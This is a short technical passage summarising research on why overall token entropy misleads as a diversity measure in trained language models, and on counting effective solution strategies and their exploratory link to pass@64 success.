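Yu and colleagues give a good reason why overall entropy is misleading. At all 12 endpoints they showed, wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was clear at 10 of the 12. Suppose right answers average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, overall entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied. An entropy bonus would resist this fall, although the fall comes entirely from the model making fewer mistakes.

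They also sorted correct answers by solution strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy across them. Four equally common strategies count as 4. If one of them grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the effective number is 2.6. Every trained model they could measure had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the original effective number.

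Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger, but these figures come from only six and five methods respectively, and Yu and colleagues call the link exploratory. Counting strategies is also much harder than logging entropy, because a person or another model has to judge whether two solutions use the same idea.
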